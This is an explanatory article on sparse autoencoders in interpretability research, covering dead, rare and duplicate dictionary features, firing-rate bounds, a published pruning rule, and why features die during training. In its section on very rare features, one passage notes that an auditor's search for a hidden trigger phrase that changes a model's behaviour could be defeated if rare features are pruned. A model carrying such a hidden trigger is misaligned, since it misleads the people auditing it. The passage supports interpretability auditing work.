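# Pruning unused and redundant features in sparse autoencoders and learned dictionaries

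## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what makes a feature unused or redundant?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token (a word or a fragment of one). The individual entries in this vector, called neurons, are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to Korean text, HTTP requests, English dialogue and academic citations. An SAE rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, or feature, ideally corresponds to one concept.

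Much of a dictionary may be of little use. Some features never fire on any input, some fire a handful of times in millions of tokens, and some repeat one another. Pruning a dictionary means deleting or merging such features.

Pruning dictionary features is different from pruning a network's weights. Weight pruning sets some of the weights to zero to reduce the computation needed to run the network, and this changes what the network computes. Deleting a dictionary feature shortens the description of the network but leaves the network itself unchanged. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained SAEs on language models before and after weight pruning, and found that rarely firing features were more likely than frequent ones to reappear afterwards. This finding is about the effects of weight pruning, and doesn't establish whether a rare feature is worth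 keeping in a dictionary.

### Superposition and the SAE equations

Dictionaries have more entries than the activation vector has dimensions because networks store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. A two-dimensional space has room for only two perpendicular directions, so a third must overlap with at least one of them. The usual measure of overlap is cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions scaled to length one. It is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small trained networks store extra features as overlapping directions when the features are sparse, which causes some interference between them.

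Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Three directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, so each pair has a dot product of −1/2. If one feature is present with strength 1, projecting the activation onto the three directions gives 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the feature strengths exactly. If all three features are present with equal strength, they cancel, and the activation looks the same as when none is present. The scheme works as long as such coincidences are rare.

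An SAE tries to undo this packing. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be an activation vector with $n$ entries, and let the dictionary have $M$ features, where $M$ is usually several times $n$. As Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) describe in *Jumping Ahead*, an encoder and an activation function $\sigma$ turn the vector into feature activations $\mathbf{f}$. The activation of feature $i$ is

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_{\text{enc},i})$$

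where $\mathbf{w}_i$ is row $i$ of the encoder matrix and $b_{\text{enc},i}$ is the feature's bias. A decoder then turns the activations back into an approximation of the vector:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Feature $i$ therefore has two parts. The encoder row, with its bias, determines when the feature fires and how strongly. Column $\mathbf{d}_i$ of the decoder matrix is the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction. One part can have a problem when the other does not. A feature may have a sensible direction but never fire because of its encoder row, and two features may add the same direction on different inputs.

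Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity term, with a coefficient $\lambda$ that sets the balance:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))$$

The natural choice for $S$ is L0, the number of active features on an input, but L0 changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. Bricken and colleagues used L1, the sum of the activation sizes, together with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. L1 provides a gradient, but it penalises the size of activations as well as their number, so it shrinks every activation toward zero. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) replaced the penalty with TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest activations on each input and so fixes L0 directly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed JumpReLU, which zeroes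 activations below a threshold learned separately for each feature, and trained it with an L0 penalty using an approximate gradient.

Training usually holds every decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ at length one. Otherwise, an SAE with an L1 penalty could halve its encoder weights and double its decoder directions, which would halve the penalty without changing any reconstruction. This convention matters for pruning because it makes the activation $f_i$ equal to the length of what feature $i$ contributes, and the cosine similarity of two features' directions equal to their dot product.

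### A dictionary of four features

In this example, activations have two entries, and the first is positive on every input in the sample. The dictionary below uses ReLU, with all biases zero. The last column gives each feature's activation on the input $\mathbf{x} = (2.6,\ 0.8)$.

| Feature | Encoder weights | Decoder direction | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, −0.375) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.375) | (0.96, −0.28) | 1 |
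| 3 | (0, 1.25) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |

For feature 1 the encoder computes 0.5 × 2.6 − 0.375 × 0.8 = 1. For feature 4 it computes −2.6, which ReLU sets to zero. The reconstruction is

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = 1\,(1,\,0) + 1\,(0.96,\,-0.28) + 1\,(0.6,\,0.8) + 0\,(0,\,1) = (2.56,\ 0.52)$$

The squared error is 0.04² + 0.28² = 0.08. L0 is 3, and L1 is also 3.

Feature 4 is dead because it fires only when the first entry is negative, which never happens in this sample. Deleting it therefore doesn't change any reconstruction.

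Features 1 and 2 are duplicates. They fire on the same inputs with the same strength, and their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Feature 1 can replace both if its strength is doubled to 2. The reconstruction is then (2.6, 0.8), which is exact. L0 falls from 3 to 2, but L1 stays at 3. An L1 penalty is the same for one feature at strength 2 as for two copies at strength 1, so it doesn't discourage duplicates. Deleting feature 2 without doubling feature 1's strength gives (1.6, 0.8), and the squared error rises from 0.08 to 1.

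Feature 3 is harder to classify because its direction overlaps with that of feature 1 (cosine similarity 0.6), yet on the input (0.6, 0.8) it fires alone and reconstructs the vector perfectly. Suppose that after the merger we also delete feature 3 and refit feature 1 on the original input. The best strength for feature 1 rises from 2 to 2.6, and a squared error of 0.64 remains. The two features are entangled, because the best strength for one depends on whether the other is present, but they are distinct, because feature 1 can absorb only part of what feature 3 did.

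### Dead, rare, duplicate, and entangled but distinct

Deadness is always relative to a sample. The firing rate of feature $i$ over $N$ inputs is the share of them on which it is active:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\,[\,f_i(\mathbf{x}_n) \neq 0\,]$$

A dead feature has $p_i = 0$ in the sample, or so close to zero that the researcher treats it as zero. If one input in 100,000 had a negative first entry, feature 4 above would be rare instead of dead, and deleting it would lose whatever it recorded about that input. In real dictionaries, many rare features can look dead in a given sample. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran 10 million tokens of web text through SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on the model Gemma 2 9B. On average, 15% of the features in a layer never fired. On text closer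 to the SAEs' own training data, the figure was 1%, so most of the features that looked dead on the web text do fire on other inputs.

In the simplest account, dead and duplicate features both arise when a dictionary has more entries than the layer has concepts. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) starts from an ideal in which features and concepts correspond one to one. Any surplus entry then either matches no concept, which makes it dead, or shares a concept with another entry, which makes it redundant. But nobody knows the right number of concepts, and it depends on how finely one divides them, since "beer bottle", for example, may be one concept or several.

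That example comes from *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026), which compared a ReLU SAE with a dictionary from the paper's own method, ConSDL, on the image model CLIP. The ReLU dictionary had a feature that responded broadly to beer-related objects. Five ConSDL features had directions close to that feature's, each with a cosine similarity above 0.7, and responded to narrower things such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. The five had similarities of about 0.5 with each other, and the sets of images that activated any two of them overlapped by 36% to 57%.

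Five directions with pairwise similarity 0.5 each have a similarity of 0.77 with their own average, so the broad feature sits roughly where an average of the five narrow ones would. The features more likely overlap because their content is related than because the dictionary lacks room. The Welch bound, a classical result that Shi and colleagues quote, gives the lowest similarity that the most similar pair in a set of directions can have. For this dictionary's 12,288 directions in CLIP's 768 dimensions, the bound is about 0.035, far below 0.5. Merging the features would save four entries but lose the distinction between a bubble and a bottle neck.

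Such overlap seems to be common. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reviews earlier evidence that many features are approximately mixtures of a few more basic ones. It also reviews evidence that larger dictionaries tend to divide broad features into narrow variants (feature splitting) or leave a broad feature inactive in some cases where a narrow one activates instead (feature absorption).

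### What the surplus costs

Dead features waste capacity. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that if 70% of a 32,000-entry dictionary is dead, at most 9,600 entries are left to represent concepts. Those entries have to make up for the dead ones, and each may end up representing several concepts, which is the problem SAEs are meant to solve. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features were dead in SAEs trained without countermeasures, which made reconstruction substantially worse. They also cite a dictionary of 34 million features in which only 12 million were alive.

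Unused features also waste computation, because a standard encoder multiplies the activation vector by every row, including rows whose output is always zero. Enlarging the dictionary can therefore increase computation faster than it increases the number of features in use. *ELROND* (2026), a study of image-generating diffusion models, tested SAEs of six sizes, all trained on the same 50,000 vectors with 32 features active on each. In the smallest dictionary, 1,497 of 2,048 entries (73%) fired at least once, compared with 9,228 of 65,536 (14%) in the largest. Each doubling of the dictionary increased the number of active features by 40% to 50%. The largest dictionary also had more entries than there were training vectors, and a bigger sample might well have activated more of them.

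Automated labelling pipelines collect text on which a feature fires and ask a language model to describe the pattern. A feature that never fires gives them nothing to label, so only live features add to the cost of labelling. These include duplicates, whose labels repeat ones already in the dictionary. Paulo and colleagues put the price of generating descriptions at 200 dollars per million features. That is a small expense, so duplicates probably waste more human attention than money, because a search for one concept returns several entries and someone has to work out whether they differ.

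Duplicates and entangled features also make counts misleading. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, but warned that many of these features likely overlap. Shi and colleagues describe a case from Braun and colleagues (2024) in which an ordinary SAE used 593 features for a cluster around a single direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output as well as its later activations used two.

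Choi and colleagues report a "usable fraction", which is one minus the share of features that are dead or have a near-copy. This can undercount the features worth keeping, because it excludes every copy of a duplicated feature when one should stay. The four-feature dictionary above has a usable fraction of 1/4, because features 1 and 2 both count as duplicates, but feature 3 and one of the pair are worth keeping. In one of their trial versions, a dictionary of 12,288 features for the language model Pythia-160M had no dead features and 3,191 duplicates, for a usable fraction of 0.74. If the duplicates all came in pairs, half of them could stay, and the surplus would be 13% of the dictionary instead of 26%.

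Removing every unused and redundant feature from an SAE would still not reveal how many features the network has. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared nine SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. About 35% of the features in one of them had no counterpart in any of the other eight, so the number of features left after pruning depends on the training run as well as the network.

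## How rare must a feature be before it counts as unused?

There is no agreed firing rate below which a feature counts as unused. Researchers who train SAEs often call a feature dead if it has not fired in the last 10 million tokens, but such a feature may only be rare. One published pruning rule can delete features that fired hundreds of times during training.

### Measuring and plotting firing rates

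Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured firing rates by running 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens (about 10 million tokens) through a language model and its SAEs. They left special tokens out of the count.

Researchers usually plot firing rates as a histogram, with the number of features on the vertical axis and the rates on a horizontal axis that is normally logarithmic because they differ so much. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) studied MAIRA-2, a model that drafts chest X-ray reports. In a sample of 500,000 tokens, one feature of their SAE fired on 99.3% of tokens and another on only 159 tokens, or 0.03%. On a linear axis, the second rate would look the same as zero.

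A histogram of firing rates on a logarithmic axis cannot show zero, so it omits features that never fired unless they have a separate bar. The lowest rate it can show is one firing in the whole sample, followed by two firings, three firings and so on. Gaps at the left edge therefore come from counting whole firings, not from the SAE. Some histograms also have a separate cluster of features at very low rates.

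The firing rates of all features add up to the average L0, so the mean rate is the average L0 divided by the number of features. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained SAEs on GraphCast, including one with 4,096 features and 32 active on each input. Its mean rate was 0.8%. With 16 million features and the same L0, the mean rate would be 2 in a million. A cutoff of 1 in a million is thousands of times below the mean in the small dictionary but half the mean in the large one, where it could remove a large share of the features.

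### Detection windows

Many training methods reset dead features or give them extra updates, so the training code has to track how long each feature has gone without activating. Gao and colleagues counted a feature as dead after 10 million tokens without an activation. By this standard, 7% of the 16 million features in their largest SAE were dead. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) used a window of the same length and found fewer than 0.025% of features inactive at any logged step. MacMillan and Ouellette used a window of 5 million activation vectors, and Bouzid and colleagues used only 100,000 tokens, about 12 training batches.

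Some tests count a feature as unused even if it fires a few times. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a check, run every 1,000 training steps, that resets any feature that has fired fewer than five times since the previous check. Rajamanoharan and colleagues called a feature dead if it fired on fewer than one token in 10 million. Their sample was slightly larger than 10 million tokens, so a feature could fire once and still count as dead.

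Researchers also look for dead features after training. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial activations, counted the features that never activated over 1 million samples.

Percentages of dead features are therefore comparable only when they are measured over the same window, because a shorter window makes more features look dead. A short window does less harm in training, where a feature wrongly counted as dead gets some unneeded help, than in pruning, where it is deleted.

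### What zero firings can establish

Suppose a feature fires on each input with probability $p$, independently of the other inputs. The chance that it stays silent for $N$ inputs is $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

For 10 million tokens, the bound is 3 in 10 million, or about one firing per 3.3 million tokens. A feature with a true rate of 1 in 10 million would not fire in 37% of such samples, so a sample of this size cannot reliably distinguish it from a feature that never fires.

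| Inputs without a firing | Used by | 95% upper bound on the firing rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Bouzid and colleagues | 3 in 100,000 |
| 1 million | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 3 in 1 million |
| 5 million | MacMillan and Ouellette | 6 in 10 million |
| 10 million | Gao and colleagues, *Beyond Token Scale* | 3 in 10 million |

The bound applies to a single feature chosen in advance. With many features in a dictionary, it is more likely that at least one fires more often than the bound but is silent in the sample by chance. Being 95% confident that every silent feature in a dictionary of 100,000 fires below the bound requires replacing 0.05 in the formula with 0.05/100,000. This raises the bound from 3/N to about 14.5/N, which is 1.5 in a million for 10 million tokens.

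Real tokens also aren't independent. A feature for chess openings might fire a hundred times in one article about chess and never in the next thousand articles. Suppose that the text comes in independent sequences of $L$ tokens, and that whenever a feature's topic comes up the feature fires on $b$ tokens of that sequence. The sample contains $N/L$ sequences, so silence throughout bounds the share of sequences with the topic at $3L/N$. Each of those sequences has $b$ firings among its $L$ tokens, and the bound on the firing rate becomes

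$$\frac{3L}{N} \times \frac{b}{L} = \frac{3b}{N}$$

If a feature fires 100 times in each sequence where it appears, observing no firings in 10 million tokens only shows that its rate is below 3 in 100,000. This bound is a hundred times weaker than it would be if tokens were independent, and it is weaker still if several sequences come from the same document.

The weather model GraphCast illustrates this problem. It has 40,962 activation vectors for each snapshot of the globe, so a window of 5 million vectors covers only 122 snapshots. The snapshots are six hours apart, so if training used them in chronological order, the window would span about a month, and a feature for winter sea ice could look dead every summer.

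Even a perfect bound holds only for the kind of text in the sample, as the comparison by Paulo and colleagues showed.

### The pruning rule of Ge and colleagues

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, deleted features after training with a rule that combines firing rate with two other tests. They were tracing how features in one part of the language model GPT-2 Small affect features in later parts, and wanted to remove features they considered trivial. Each of their dictionaries had 24,576 features, trained with an L1 penalty on one billion tokens of web text. The rule deletes a feature if any of the following holds:

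- its decoder direction has a length (norm) below 0.99
- its largest activation is below 1
- its firing rate is below 1 in a million

Ge and colleagues could use the norm test because they capped the length of each decoder direction at one during training instead of fixing it there. An L1 penalty favours longer directions, so the direction of a feature that helps reconstruction should lengthen until it reaches the cap. They took a shorter length as a sign that the feature wasn't useful. The test would never remove anything from an SAE with fixed lengths.

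The activation test removes features whose largest activation is below 1. These features contribute little even when they fire most strongly, because no feature's direction is longer than 1 and so the vector they add is always shorter than 1. Ge and colleagues scaled the input vectors to a length of √768, or about 27.7, which limits each such feature's contribution to 3.6% of the input's length. They also found that these features fired in unrelated situations and were hard to interpret. They chose the threshold of 1 by experiment, and it would need adjusting for an SAE whose inputs are scaled differently.

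The firing-rate test targets features that are "too local" to be useful. Ge and colleagues, who again set the threshold by experiment, found that many of these features responded to a specific token in a specific context. Such features are not necessarily dead. A feature that fires just under once per million tokens would fire almost 1,000 times in a billion training tokens.

Their appendix is inconsistent about how the three criteria combine. In the detailed description, meeting one criterion is enough for deletion, but a summary of the training settings joins the three with "and", which would delete far fewer features. They describe the kinds of features removed but don't report how many each criterion removed. After pruning, they retrained the decoder and a scaling factor for the activations, using reconstruction error alone. They did this mainly to undo the shrinkage that L1 causes, though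 they note that it may also repair damage from the pruning. Without a measurement between the two steps, we can't tell how much damage the deletions did.

### Are very rare features trivial?

Ge and colleagues deleted features that they describe as responding to specific tokens in specific contexts, arguing that a feature for one word in one phrase reveals little about how a model combines concepts. That is reasonable for their purpose, but someone auditing a model may need to keep such features. *Position* (2025) recommends SAEs for discovering unknown concepts, and an auditor who doesn't know what to look for can't assume that it is common. If a model had a hidden trigger phrase that changed its behaviour, the feature for that phrase would fit the same description as the features Ge and colleagues deleted.

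Some useful features are fairly rare. The feature that fired on 159 of 500,000 tokens in the radiology SAE responded to mentions of a raised hemidiaphragm (half of the muscle under the lungs). It was among the most interpretable in the dictionary. A language model given its description could predict where it fired with an F1 score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. Bouzid and colleagues saw no correlation between firing rate and interpretability across the dictionary. In GraphCast, MacMillan and Ouellette found a feature that tracked tropical cyclones, which were present at about 1 in 10,000 points on the model's grid. Its F1 score for detecting cyclones was 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron.

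Both concepts occur at least 100 times more often than Ge and colleagues' cutoff requires, so neither example shows that the cutoff is too high. But both examples come from specialised models. If chest X-ray reports made up 1 in 10,000 tokens of a general model's text, a hemidiaphragm feature that fired at the same rate within those reports would fire on about 3 tokens in 100 million overall. It would fall below the cutoff and would probably look dead in a 10-million-token window. So whether a concept is rare enough to delete depends heavily on the text used to measure its frequency.

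A trivial feature can get a high interpretability score, because a feature for one word in one phrase is easy to describe. A description can also score well despite being too broad. Gao and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" can score well for this feature if the scoring doesn't penalise false positives enough. Gao and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as features become rarer and more specific.

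Checking a rare feature properly takes a lot of text. Bouzid and colleagues used 50 examples to describe each feature and another 200 to score the description. The feature was active in about half of the examples in each set, which requires about 125 firings. For a feature that fires once in a million tokens, collecting that many takes 125 million tokens on average, and more if only strong activations are used, as they were in this study.

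*SynthSAEBench* gives direct evidence that features labelled dead may still fire. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 features on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions. Dead features became more common in BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at the lowest L0 they tried, 15. A BatchTopK SAE fixes only the average number of active features per input across a batch, and a Matryoshka SAE also trains nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own. The features labelled dead did fire occasionally, but too rarely to be detected in the window used.

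These features were probably not recording rare concepts. The rarest direction in the benchmark was set to fire on about 500 of every million samples, so a feature that tracked it well would fire too often to be counted as dead. The features weren't surplus either, because the dictionary had only a quarter as many entries as there were directions to learn. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that training had settled into a poor solution. Their result gives reason to distrust the label "dead", but it is little evidence about the value of rare features in language models, where some concepts may be far rarer than any in the benchmark.

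The weight-pruning study by Borobia and colleagues seems to support keeping rare features. They sorted each original model's features into five equal groups by firing rate. They counted a feature as surviving if it and a feature from the pruned model's SAE were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. When they removed the smallest 30% of weights from Gemma 3 1B, 76.0% of the rarest group survived, compared with 14.6% of the most common group. In 11 of 17 comparisons, survival fell at every step from the rarest group to the most common. They suggest that common features are easier to disrupt because they rely on weights that many features share.

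Rare features may match before and after pruning because they hardly moved from a shared starting point during training. SAEs trained on the same model with different random seeds shared fewer than 4% of their features by this measure, while SAEs trained on a model before and after light pruning shared 50% to 80%. Borobia and colleagues take this gap as evidence that their comparisons measure the effects of pruning, but they used one seed as the reference for those comparisons. If the SAEs trained before and after pruning began from the same random directions, any feature that hardly moved would have a match, whatever it represented. Rare features are the most likely to move little. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) notes that, for an isolated feature, the average gradient on the decoder is proportional to the firing rate, so the same error produces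 a smaller update for a rarer feature. Repeating the comparison with different seeds before and after pruning would test this explanation.

Borobia and colleagues also use "rare" less strictly. The mean firing rate in their Gemma 3 dictionary was 0.7%, since 64 of 9,216 features were active on each token. They evaluated their SAEs on 300,000 tokens, too few to distinguish a rate of 1 in a million from zero, so their result provides little evidence about features near Ge and colleagues' cutoff.

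Surviving features also did not turn out to matter more to the model. Borobia and colleagues switched off the 100 best-matched and 100 worst-matched features one at a time, and the average change in the model's predictions differed between the groups by at most 1.2%. The test was probably not sensitive enough to find a difference, because it replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions. In the unpruned models, these reconstructions missed 36% to 41% of the variance, and that error may account for most of the change in both groups.

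Keeping every rare feature wouldn't guarantee that an auditor finds a rare concept, because the SAE may never have learned a feature for it. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a search of bird photographs for purple underparts. None of the four images retrieved through the SAE showed them. According to the paper, too few photographs showed purple underparts for the SAE to learn a feature for them.

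### Features that fire on almost every input

Dense features are at the opposite extreme, and researchers often define them as features that fire on more than 10% of tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that dense features made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary even in their least sparse SAEs. These features can look like training errors because no single concept seems to explain them. The radiology feature that fired on 99.3% of tokens, for instance, had an F1 score of only 0.40.

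Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense features come from the training procedure or from the model. They took the activations of one layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the part along the dense features' directions, and trained a new SAE on the rest. It learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense features, the new SAE still learned dense features. This is good evidence that dense features represent something in the model's activations.

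Some of that content is information a model needs on nearly every token. Sun and colleagues found dense features that tracked the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and others that promoted words with a particular first letter. Many of the dense features came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A feature's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent both directions along a line. Deleting one of the pair as redundant would lose half the information.

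## Why do features die?

Some features begin training with encoder weights that prevent any input from activating them. Others fire at first and then stop, often because a sparsity penalty pushes their activations to zero. A firing rate of zero doesn't distinguish between these cases. Both kinds of feature tend to stay dead because a feature's weights get a training signal only from inputs on which it fires.

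### How a silent feature gets stuck

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. Feature $i$ has an encoder row $\mathbf{w}_i$ and a bias $b_i$, which give a pre-activation $z_i = \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i$, the value before ReLU. Let $\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ be the error that the reconstruction leaves. The gradients of the squared error are

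$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \mathbf{w}_i} = -2\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{r})\;\mathbb{1}[z_i > 0]\;\mathbf{x} \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \mathbf{d}_i} = -2\,f_i\,\mathbf{r}$$

If $z_i$ is negative, the indicator $\mathbb{1}[z_i > 0]$ and the activation $f_i$ are both zero, so both gradients are zero. The gradient for $b_i$ is zero too, and an L1 penalty adds no gradient because its gradient passes through the same ReLU. A feature with a negative pre-activation on every input therefore gets no gradient.

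A dead feature can get zero gradient even when it would reduce the error. The four-feature dictionary in the first section left an error of (0.04, 0.28) on the input (2.6, 0.8). Feature 4, the dead one, has the direction (0, 1). If it fired with strength 0.28, the squared error would fall from 0.08 to 0.0016. But its pre-activation on this input is −2.6, so its gradient is zero.

With TopK, a feature can die even if its pre-activation is positive. If $k$ other features have larger pre-activations on every input, TopK always sets this one to zero, so it gets no gradient.

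Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a small example of an SAE that is stuck. Two concepts have perpendicular directions and never occur together. The SAE has two features, and on each input only the one with the larger pre-activation can fire. Suppose feature 1 fires for both concepts and feature 2 is dead. At best, feature 1 reconstructs each concept as (1/2, 1/2), for a total squared error of 1. Using one feature per concept would reduce the error to zero, but every gradient is already zero, so training doesn't change the features. Tang and colleagues prove that similar points exist much more generally, though the proof doesn't establish how often training ends up at one.

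A dead feature can come back if other parameters change, for example if competing features shrink. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, can also move a dead feature. Adam, a common choice for SAEs, uses running averages of past gradients, so it keeps updating a feature for a while after the feature stops activating. *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (2023) found that Adam made larger updates to dead neurons in an image network than the other optimisers tested.

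Adam's running averages can also kill a feature that fires again after a long silence. Adam divides each step by a running average of the gradient's size, which decays to almost zero while the feature is silent. With the usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, the first step after the silence is about three times as large as it would be under a steady gradient. A step that large can silence the feature again.

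### The ultralow-density cluster

The first detailed diagnosis came from work on very rare features. When Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic plotted how often their features fired, many of the histograms had two peaks, in one example at about 1 in 100,000 tokens and 1 in 10 million. Almost all the features near the higher rate were interpretable, but almost none near the lower rate were. They called the lower group the ultralow-density cluster and thought that training had produced it, since it did not seem to reflect anything in the language model. Longer training killed more of these features.

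In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Neel Nanda found a similar cluster. About 60% of the 16,384 features in Nanda's SAE fired on fewer than 1 in 10,000 tokens. The encoder rows of these features pointed in nearly the same direction, with 97.5% having a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's average. One input activated 95% of the features at once. Their decoder directions, however, were scattered.

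A second SAE trained with a different random seed had almost the same shared encoder direction (cosine similarity 0.96). Nanda took this as a sign that the direction reflected something real in the language model, but couldn't work out what it meant. Forcing the encoder to avoid that direction produced a new cluster around a different direction.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) offered an explanation in February of that year, in a note that its authors asked readers to treat as preliminary. It starts with the L1 penalty. For a feature that is barely firing, the slope of the loss with respect to its activation is

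$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f_i} = \lambda - 2\,\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{r}$$

Training pushes a feature's activation down unless $\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{r}$ is greater than $\lambda/2$, so the feature's direction must account for enough of the remaining error to outweigh the penalty. A new feature has a random direction. In the 512 dimensions that Bricken and colleagues used, the dot product of a random direction with the error is typically about 4% of the error's length. Training therefore pushes many features to stop firing before they have learned a useful direction.

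The shared encoder direction arises because these SAEs subtracted the decoder bias from the input before encoding it. Some of the language model's neurons were only weakly active across the whole dataset, so their entries were nearly constant after the subtraction. An encoder weight on a constant entry works like an extra bias. Each time training lowers a feature's activation, it lowers the feature's actual bias and also shifts the weights on these entries so that they contribute a negative amount. The constants are the same for every feature, so all the failing features move in the same direction. The constants depend mainly on the language model and its data, which would explain why a new seed gave the same result.

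This account fits most of Nanda's findings, and Anthropic confirmed some of its implications on larger models. It fits less well with how often these features fired late in Nanda's training run, which rose from below 1 in 100,000 tokens to between 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 10,000. If the features were simply dying, they should have become steadily rarer, as a commenter on Nanda's post predicted. But this is weak evidence against the account, because Nanda was also resetting the rarest features every 120 million tokens, and a bug in the code let decoder lengths drift.

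### Features that are dead before training starts

The L1 penalty can't explain deaths in TopK SAEs, which don't use one. Simon and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on several models with the same settings, so differences in how many features died had to come from the models' activations. Almost no features died on GPT-2, but 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. On ESM3, a protein language model, the share ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

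In the layers with many dead features, a few entries of the activation vector were large and almost constant across all tokens. Suppose one entry is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A feature whose random initial encoder weight on the large entry is 0.01 gets +10 from it on every input and always fires, while a feature whose initial weight is −0.01 gets −10 and is dead before training starts.

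In general, let $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ be the mean activation vector, and let $\boldsymbol{\sigma}$ hold the standard deviation of each entry. The biases start at zero, so the pre-activation splits into a constant shift and a signal that depends on the input:

$$z_i = \underbrace{\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \boldsymbol{\mu}}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{\mathbf{w}_i \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu})}_{\text{signal}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\lVert \boldsymbol{\mu} \rVert}{\lVert \boldsymbol{\sigma} \rVert}$$

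The ratio $\gamma$ measures how large the shifts are relative to the signals. When $\gamma$ is high, whether a feature dies depends mostly on whether its encoder row happens to point towards or away from the mean.

### The two death-rate formulas

Simon and colleagues used $\gamma$ to derive the share of features that start out dead. Each encoder row starts as a random unit vector in $n$ dimensions, so its dot product with a fixed vector $\mathbf{v}$ is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert / \sqrt{n}$. The shifts therefore have a standard deviation of $\lVert \boldsymbol{\mu} \rVert / \sqrt{n}$ across features, and the signals have a typical standard deviation of $\lVert \boldsymbol{\sigma} \rVert / \sqrt{n}$.

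A feature with a negative shift survives if the signal outweighs the shift on at least one of $N$ inputs. Let $C$ be the number of standard deviations that a normal signal exceeds once in $N$ inputs on average, so $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 100,000 inputs, $C$ is 4.26. A feature is dead if its shift is below $-C \lVert \boldsymbol{\sigma} \rVert / \sqrt{n}$. Dividing this threshold by the standard deviation of the shifts gives

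$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

The number of dimensions cancels, so the formula applies to models of any width.

With TopK, a feature must also rank among the $k$ largest of the $M$ features on some input. When $\gamma$ is high, the features with the largest shifts win on nearly every input. The bar is then roughly constant, at $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/M)$ standard deviations of the shifts. Replacing zero with this bar gives

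$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

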